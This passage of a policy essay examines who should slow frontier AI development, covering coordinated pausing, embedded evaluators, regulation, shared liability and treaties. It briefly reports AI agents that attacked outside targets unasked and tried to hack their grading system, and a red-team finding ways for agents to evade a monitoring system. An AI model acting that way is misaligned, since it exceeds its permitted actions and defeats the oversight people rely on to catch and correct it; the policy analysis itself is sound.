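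The calculation makes the agreement look stronger than it is, for two reasons. It assumes that a developer that cheats loses its advantage once its rival catches it, but a few months of secret AI development might produce a lasting lead. It also ignores cheating near the end of the year, which A may notice too late to punish. An agreement that ends when the developers meet a safety condition, rather than on a fixed date, is less open to this late cheating.

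Conditional promises can also fail because nobody moves first. If A promises to slow down when B does, and B promises to slow down when A does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. They need a common starting date or somebody willing to go first. Suppose there are five developers, and A will slow down whatever happens, B if one other does, C if two do, D if three do and E if all four do. All five then slow down, but if A also waits for one other, none of them does.

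OpenAI made an early promise of this type in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would have had to judge the rival's values and its odds, and a company that doesn't want to stop can easily decide that either falls short. A useful commitment names the other companies and specifies what each must do, who will check, and how long a company has to respond.

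### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a fuller procedure in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose developer A's new model fails a set of these tests. A pauses some of its work, which might include releasing the model or training it further. The other developers receive notice that a model with dangerous capabilities exists, and they pause related work. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place. The developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds, and the process starts again whenever another model fails.

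Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and each seems to have a weak point:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can keep a failed test quiet |
| Collective agreement | Terms that the participants have accepted | Each may still interpret its own test results generously |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and a failure by any of them triggers a pause | The auditor depends on companies to let it in |
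| Legal requirement | The law | Legislation is slow, and national laws may not reach foreign rivals |

The scheme improves on a promise to pause alone because it gives a company less reason to hide a danger. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic's old promise gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. If everyone pauses, the company that reports the danger doesn't fall behind. A company in fourth place may even be tempted to report failures eagerly, because they stop the leaders. A shared auditor would help with both problems.

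Verification is harder than the trigger, because a company might secretly continue a training run under another name. Someone with access to its computing records and researchers would be much more likely to notice. Alaga and Schuett also thought developers would have to find a way to coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and it is still disputed whether they can.

### What became of earlier promises

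Sixteen companies signed a looser set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which severe risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

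That was, at least on paper, a promise to pause, and it resembled the first steps of coordinated pausing. But each company set its own thresholds, and none had to stop because a rival's model had crossed one.

The signatories kept the easier parts of their Seoul commitments better than the harder ones. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks, leaving eight of the twenty signatories without one by its count. xAI produced a draft framework for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and taken more than a month to publish detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

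In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed companies' 2023 promises more systematically, scoring 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they chose not to describe, so the scores are better evidence of what outsiders could verify than of what companies did. But what outsiders can verify is almost as important for a conditional commitment, because companies cannot respond to a rival's restraint unless they can see it.

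In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, no frontier developer had yet faced a very expensive test of the Seoul promises. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. It argued that stopping alone would not help, which amounts to a complaint that the earlier promises were not conditional on one another.

### The September 2026 episode

The developers' most public attempt to agree began on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Earlier that week, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's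 agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models.

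He asked every frontier company to let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. He said Anthropic would do this immediately, whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. The final step he proposed was coordination with authoritarian governments, which he considered a job for states.

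Other AI leaders replied quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". (Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. According to Martin, Google's leaders also agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

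These replies supported slowing the industry down, but they were far from an agreement to do it, since none named a rate of progress, a trigger or a date. Only the pledge on evaluators was specific enough to break, and it worked much as the chain of five developers would. Anthropic made the pledge first, without a condition, and OpenAI followed the same day. The companies then made the idea more formal in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

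### Who had access by December

Anthropic brought in six people from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants outsiders to see the evidence it cannot publish and report their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

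OpenAI named four groups a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Its conclusions, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, test results and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
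| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for a team of six over four months | Two reports, with an account of the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as it goes along, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

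In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

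In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, though OpenAI can reasonably say that it has kept its weaker promise under the White House accord. The difference matters when each company promises to act only if another does, because a company that nominally follows the leader while doing half as much may still meet the next company's condition.

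It is much harder to say whether anyone has slowed down. Anthropic has reported a delay of at least six weeks in starting its next training run, and OpenAI has paused training. Berkowitz notes that OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, though by December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the most capable models on the market. These are the companies' own accounts of particular delays. To show that progress at the frontier has slowed, somebody would have to compare its rate before and after September and allow for the speed-up caused by AI itself. OpenAI has since released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. More such data from every developer would make the comparison possible.

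For now, evaluators can mostly publish their conclusions but not the evidence behind them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, again on the ground that it could speed up other developers. This is a problem for conditional commitments, because the details that would prove to a rival that Anthropic has slowed down may also help the rival go faster.

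A shared auditor could solve this problem by seeing the details at every company and telling the others only whether each has kept its word. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the closest the industry has to Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor. But its separate arrangements with the two companies do not require either to pause when METR finds a problem at the other. Transluce could not be the shared auditor on its present terms, because it cannot publish results about unreleased models, which are the ones a company would be most likely to cheat with.

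### Whether a few companies should write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected within days of Amodei's essay. He thinks a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics similarly fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up.

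Whether an agreement would favor the leading companies depends on its terms. A limit on the pace of development that applies only to the most capable models holds back the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. A common standard that requires every developer to host evaluators and write long risk reports would favor the leaders, since a company with a thousand staff can absorb the cost more easily than one with fifty. The industry could answer much of the objection by limiting the pace of only the most capable models and scaling other duties to a company's size. Gomez and Palihapitiya have business interests here, as Amodei does, but outsiders can examine how a rule affects competition without trusting any of them.

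Making the rules fair to smaller companies would not settle who has the right to set them. People who will never work for an AI company have a large stake in how fast the technology moves, and an agreement among five chief executives gives them no vote. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say. A defender of industry agreement can reply that the companies, by racing, already set the pace without anyone's vote, and that agreeing to slow down would give the public more time to decide. This is a good argument for a temporary agreement on published terms, but it does little to justify letting the companies decide permanently how much danger other people should accept.

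### Whether company-controlled audits are worth much

Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, has objected that audits are weak when the audited company controls them. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf develops this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth as much, he expects many will eventually apply for jobs there.

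Some arrangements at OpenAI address this. Transluce takes no payment from the company and will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Apollo must accept redactions of confidential material, but OpenAI cannot ask for one just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.

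Control over access is a harder problem to solve than money. A company may not renew a pilot with an evaluator that embarrasses it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The researchers at Nightingale thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

An audit that a company controls can still be better than having no outside evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to test models shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described how two researchers spent three weeks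 testing the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began testing. As a result, OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

OpenAI had good reason to want that fault fixed, however. A finding that it had broken an agreement with Anthropic would be much less welcome, and an evaluator that depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access would need some courage to publish it. Company-controlled audits are therefore better suited to helping honest companies correct mistakes than to catching a company that cheats. The developers could strengthen these audits by agreeing that if one developer expels an evaluator or restricts its access, the others may treat this as a breach.

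### Developers who stay outside

An agreement binds only those who sign it. A company outside it benefits from the lower risk, gives up nothing, and may gain customers while the members hold back. If staying out is profitable enough, each member will question its decision to join.

The damage an outsider does depends on how far behind it is and how much the members slow down. Suppose the members are six months ahead at normal speed. If they stop, an outsider working at its usual pace catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, it needs a year, and if they slow down by a fifth, it needs two and a half years. So outsiders are a much stronger objection to a pause than to modest pacing. Amodei has made a similar point about a speed limit between countries, arguing that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up relatively little. These figures assume that the outsider makes its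 own progress. A company that depends on imitating the leaders would slow down along with them.

The members could release one another from the agreement if an outsider were, say, only two months behind them. This would protect them from the worst result and let everyone know in advance how long the agreement was likely to last. But the outsider could then end the agreement simply by carrying on. The members could offer it a seat, share safety research with it, or publicly name it as the reason for going faster. If none of that worked, they would need somebody with authority over the outsider to make it slow down.

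## The view that the duty falls on states

A government has authority over every company on its territory, including any that would refuse to sign an industry agreement. On this view, governments ought to use that authority to make all developers take more care, so that no developer loses out by being the only careful one. Supporters can base this duty on what states are able to do or on what they owe to people.

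### Capacity and protection

Only a state can change the incentives of every firm in its territory at once. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing earns a developer one point more than restraint, whatever its rival does. Suppose a government imposes a fine equivalent to 1.5 points on any developer that races. If its rival shows restraint, a developer now gets 3 points from restraint and 2.5 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 from restraint and 0.5 from racing. Restraint is better either way, so neither developer has to trust the other. If inspectors catch only half of the developers that race, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Governments can also order a company to hand over its records and prosecute executives who lie about them, which no trade association can do.

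According to the argument from protection, states owe people safety from grave harm that the authorities can foresee. People who fear a developer's next model may not break into its data centre to switch off the machines, because the state reserves the use of force for itself. The state must therefore protect them from dangers they can't lawfully stop. European human rights law includes a similar duty. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the houses below. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that the duty to protect life covers dangerous industrial activities whether or not a public body runs them.

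Under these arguments, the duty can fall on different states. The Dutch government owes protection to people in the Netherlands but has little power over a laboratory in San Francisco. Both arguments apply to the US government, because it has that power and Americans would be among the victims of a global catastrophe.

### Duties to make others comply

A government that isn't building dangerous models itself may still have a duty to make sure that developers act safely. The political philosopher Simon Caney made a similar argument about climate change in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (2014). Much of the debate had been about how to share the costs of climate policy fairly, but Caney thought it was also important to start from the harm and ask who could prevent it. He distinguished first-order duties, such as cutting one's own emissions, from second-order duties to make sure that others carry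 out their first-order duties. Someone with very low emissions can still have demanding second-order duties, because these depend on power over other people's behaviour. Those with that power can compel others, change their incentives, or make it easier for them to comply. In AI, a government could fine developers that skip safety tests, buy only from developers that pass them, or pay for verification tools that every developer can use.

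In a race, the state helps to create the duty that it enforces. If a lone developer's restraint would achieve nothing, the developer may have no first-order duty to show restraint, which seems to leave the state with nothing to enforce. But a law that binds every developer removes this excuse, because a developer that obeys it is no longer acting alone. Similarly, nobody had a duty to drive on the left until a government made everyone do it.

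Somebody also has to make the state comply with its own duties. Voters can do this, and in one famous case a court did.

### Urgenda and the plea of a small share

In 2013 the Dutch foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

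The government had argued that the Netherlands produces only about half a per cent of the world's emissions, so its cuts would hardly matter. This resembles a developer's argument that holding back alone would achieve nothing. The Court answered that each country is responsible for its own part. It reasoned that warming depends on the total amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, so no reduction is negligible. It added that any country could make the same argument, and that countries are most likely to do their part if each can be held to account. This second reason would hold even if Dutch cuts had no measurable effect, because it concerns what happens when courts everywhere accept or reject the excuse.

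The Dutch government also warned of carbon leakage, in which companies avoid strict rules by moving production abroad. The court of appeal rejected this argument in 2018 because the government hadn't substantiated it. The courts left the government free to choose its own measures. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

The judges took the figure of 25 per cent from climate scientists, who had advised that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. The Dutch government itself had once aimed for 30 per cent.

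### The International Court of Justice on due diligence

Urgenda concerned what a state owes its own residents. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, gave its opinion on what states owe one another. All the judges agreed that customary international law obliges states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Due diligence requires a state to use the means it has to prevent significant harm from activities under its control.

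The duty concerns a state's conduct, so a state that has done all it reasonably could has not broken it, even if harm follows. What counts as reasonable depends on how serious and likely the harm is, what scientists know, and what resources the state has. The ICJ considered the standard for climate change stringent. A state is not responsible for a private company's emissions as if they were its own, but it can break its duty by failing to regulate the company.

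The ICJ held that the ordinary rules of state responsibility apply to climate change, rejecting some governments' argument that it has too many causes for those rules to work. It reasoned that scientists can estimate how much each state has contributed, and that an injured state may hold one polluter responsible for its own breach without suing all the others. The injured state doesn't have to show that the breach caused it any particular damage unless it wants compensation, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. Courts have to assess that link case by case.

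### Which steps carry over to AI

| Step in the climate cases | How well it carries over |
|---|---|
| A state must act on grave dangers that it can foresee | Well, although experts agree much less about AI risk than about warming |
| A state must regulate private companies | Very well, since frontier developers are few and easy to find |
| A small share of the problem is no excuse | Well, but the United States hosts most of the leading developers and could hardly plead a small share |
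| Every reduction helps | Only partly, since foreign rivals may respond by taking the lead |
| Judges can take a target from agreed science | Badly, since scientists have agreed on no safe rate of AI progress |
| States owe due diligence to other states | Probably, although the ICJ's opinion deals only with the climate |

The claim that every reduction helps is the biggest difficulty. Burning less coal in a Dutch power station usually means less carbon dioxide in the world, but if a government slows its own developers, the leading model may come from another country instead. This resembles carbon leakage, but a court might find it easier to substantiate. The claim holds better for the risk that a system escapes control, because a country that makes its own developers more careful removes part of that danger whatever other countries do.

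The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) gives some support for extending due diligence beyond the environment. The ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters struck British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court cited every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government would be in a somewhat similar position if it knew that a developer was about to lose control of a system that can attack foreign computers.

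None of this is likely to lead to a ruling like *Urgenda* in the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention and is not bound by the ICJ's advisory opinions. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's due process clause generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence, even though county officials had known that a father was beating his son. But the lack of a legal remedy doesn't remove the moral duty, and the climate judges still gave a good answer to states that argued their share was small.

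### Whether existing law addresses the race

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that offers such a model in Europe must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more, and can order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

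The Act uses "systemic" to describe the large-scale effects that a very capable model could have on public health, safety or society as a whole. This is different from "structural" risk. A systemic risk could come from a single model, and the duties apply to each company separately. The rules don't limit how fast the best models improve.

California's SB 53 (2025) is weaker. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It may not punish employees who report dangers. But the developer writes the framework, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as one developer's model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Critch and Russell's Production Web,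 in which many firms' systems slowly make the world unlivable, would be hard to fit into that definition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic supported all three laws, but in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that it was time for binding rules.

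Laws that apply to each developer individually can still affect competition, since no developer can gain by skipping a test that all have to run. SB 53 also makes safety frameworks public, so rivals can see when a company weakens its own. But developers can still compete on everything the law leaves out, including speed. And regulators who judge each model separately may approve five models that each carry a small chance of disaster, even though nobody would have accepted the combined risk.

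Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft Senate bill that would go further, giving AI companies a duty of care and overriding state AI laws. That duty would apply to each company separately, while some other proposals address the race between companies more directly.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test and audit the models, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

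Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a developer that has trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to wait before using it to improve the next. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He says AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could become able to in the near future.

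An invented example shows how the wait would work. Suppose a developer takes six months to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The developer finishes five models in less than a year, and if nothing else slows it down, any number of later ones will also fit into that year. With a 60-day wait after each model, the first five take about 19 months, and from then on the developer can never produce more than about six a year. With a 14-day wait, the first five take between 13 and 14 months, and the limit is about 26 a year. The wait makes little difference while models take many months to build, but it matters a great deal if progress starts to run away. (The example exaggerates the delay somewhat, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.)

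The wait would also make winning less valuable. A developer that is two months ahead can use its best model to get further ahead, which is a strong reason to be first. If it has to wait 60 days, its closest rival may have caught up by then. But somebody would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

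Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg sees this as a sign of the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. If Amodei sincerely wants a 60-day wait, it also illustrates the argument from capacity, because the difference is roughly how much longer he thinks a company could wait if the law made its rivals do the same.

In September, Amodei suggested controlling the pace of frontier AI development as a whole by either limiting the computing power that developers use for capabilities research or blocking models that pass a danger threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds, administered by a qualified agency, because a developer that solved a safety problem first could move ahead first, which would give companies a competitive reason to make models safer. Parekh points out that a government with these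 powers could stop a company from even training a model, which comes close to requiring a licence to train.

### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

A government could give each company a financial interest in its rivals' safety. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes "shared residual liability". If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest between them. He models the idea on American insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

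Suppose developer A causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay $200 billion. Its four rivals, B, C, D and E, then owe the remaining $800 billion. Friedman would divide this according to how risky each company is, so if regulators rate their riskiness in the ratio 4:3:2:1, the rivals owe $320 billion, $240 billion, $160 billion and $80 billion. Under ordinary liability, they would owe nothing and might also gain A's customers.

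The proposal responds to a familiar problem with liability. A company can't lose more than it has, so once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, a bigger one would cost it no more. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. He expects that companies facing shared liability would watch one another, set up joint insurance, and share their best safety techniques. Big American law firms have formed mutual insurers of this kind even though they compete fiercely. He also thinks companies could work out what to do faster than regulators.

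Shared liability does not directly give A a bigger reason to be careful with its own models, because A still loses only what it has if it causes a catastrophe. It gives B, C, D and E a reason to make A careful, but they need a way to do so, such as the right to inspect A's work or to charge it more for joint insurance. A's share of its rivals' bills also depends on its own risk rating. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from factors such as computing power and revenue, but a big, careful company could then pay more than a small, reckless one. All five companies together might also be unable to pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. If the disaster would destroy the companies as well, the threat of a bill would give them no further reason to be careful.

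Amodei wants responsibility "apportioned based on fault", as quoted by Mowshowitz, whereas Friedman's plan for shared residual liability can make a company pay when it has done nothing wrong. That looks unfair to a company that had no part in a competitor's disaster, but less so if the company's racing was one of the reasons the competitor hurried. Such influence is typical of a structural risk, and no court could easily prove it. Friedman's plan charges companies for taking part in a dangerous competition, so no one has to decide first who was to blame. The plan is compatible with most other kinds of regulation, so a government could combine it with a speed limit.

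### Whether developers would write the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit, an idea known as regulatory capture. This is a serious objection to relying on states to act on AI risk, because governments depend on developers for much of their knowledge of the technology. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture.

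The accusation became more specific on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said that it represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. It was narrower than what Amodei had asked for in his June essay, and much narrower than what he asked for in November:

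| | June essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the government could stop** | The release of a model | The release or use of a model | Release, and training inside the company |
| **On what grounds** | Outside testing finds an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one of three causes | A model passes a danger threshold without matching safeguards |
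| **Who would decide** | The government, with protection against political favouritism | A federal judge | A qualified agency, through a defined process |

In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under the draft, however, the government would have had to prove that great harm from a model was "imminent", and it may not have evidence that strong until a dangerous system is already in use. Developers could also have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. BagheeraAltered (2026) notes in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* that the bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

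Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thinks the bill might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under current law, and that it reads as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that one critic was "viscerally angry".

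Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill. He said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the newer ideas about pacing were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill still means asking for what is in it, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would reject.

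There is a more sympathetic explanation for why the draft involves a judge. A government that can block a model can also use that power against a company it dislikes, and Amodei was on bad terms with the Trump administration. A company in that position has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. This does not explain why the harm had to be imminent, since a judge could also apply a more cautious standard.

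By the end of November, Amodei was writing that federal law should be a floor that states can build on in most areas. The public criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may ask for more in essays than in private meetings with lawmakers. The text of its next bill will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the leak.

The episode shows that regulatory capture is a real danger, but it is a poor reason to leave the matter to the companies, since an industry that regulates itself is completely captured. Karpf thinks that Amodei should not set the pace, but he also thinks that regulation shapes what markets reward and that letting a few companies race without constraints is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by paying evaluators from public funds, publishing drafts early, and making developers prove that a model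 is safe enough. They also had other proposals to choose from, and critics could tell how weak Anthropic's bill was partly by comparing it with one of these.

### States that are racing too

The other major objection is that governments want to win as much as companies do. When AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Donald Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* observes that governments can demand accountability from companies, but their own ambitions for national leadership can pull them towards faster development. Vice President JD Vance remarked that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). By the end of the month he was praising the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White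 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

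The accord creates a moral obligation with no penalty attached, so it leaves the government's main advantage over the industry unused. A company that breaks its word may face some embarrassment, but its incentives are otherwise almost unchanged. The administration has not ruled out doing more. The accord mentions future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

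A government that is unwilling to act still has a duty to do so. The principle that "ought implies can" does not excuse the US government, because it is able to regulate American companies. The president is also only one part of American government. California has passed its own law, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though, as Parekh notes, a federal law would still need the president's signature.

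The administration could defend itself better by using the argument from protection itself. If a hostile state with more powerful AI is the greater danger, a government might protect its people best by staying ahead. A careful developer that fears handing the lead to a careless one makes the same argument, though a government would have many more reasons to make it.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the lead a given rule would use up. Parekh (2026), in an earlier instalment of *AI*, cites Amodei's estimate that the American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Under the speed limit, two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would add up to about six months. A six-month lead would therefore be gone after two or three models if Chinese developers did not wait and American ones made no other progress in the meantime. To address this, Amodei would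 combine the speed limit with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would slow China down as well. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Most of his other proposals, such as embedded evaluators, incident reports and better protection against theft, take little time and so would use up much less of the lead. Stopping a foreign government from stealing a model would also help to preserve it.

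States without a frontier developer can also act, and they have no lead in AI to lose. The European Union can set conditions for selling models to its 450 million people, and a developer that wants those customers has to meet the conditions wherever it is based.

When governments regulate, they also make the remaining problem smaller. If each of two governments can answer for its own companies, only the governments still have to trust each other. That may be the hardest part, because no higher authority can fine a government that races. They would need a treaty, or some other arrangement that each has reason to believe the other will keep.

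## The view that the duty falls on international institutions

Somebody has to check that governments keep a treaty. On this view, an international institution, such as the United Nations (UN) or a new agency with its own inspectors, should do that and has the wider duty to reduce the risk, because only a body above the competing states could regulate them as a government regulates companies. States already owe one another due diligence under international law, but nobody can force a powerful state to exercise it.

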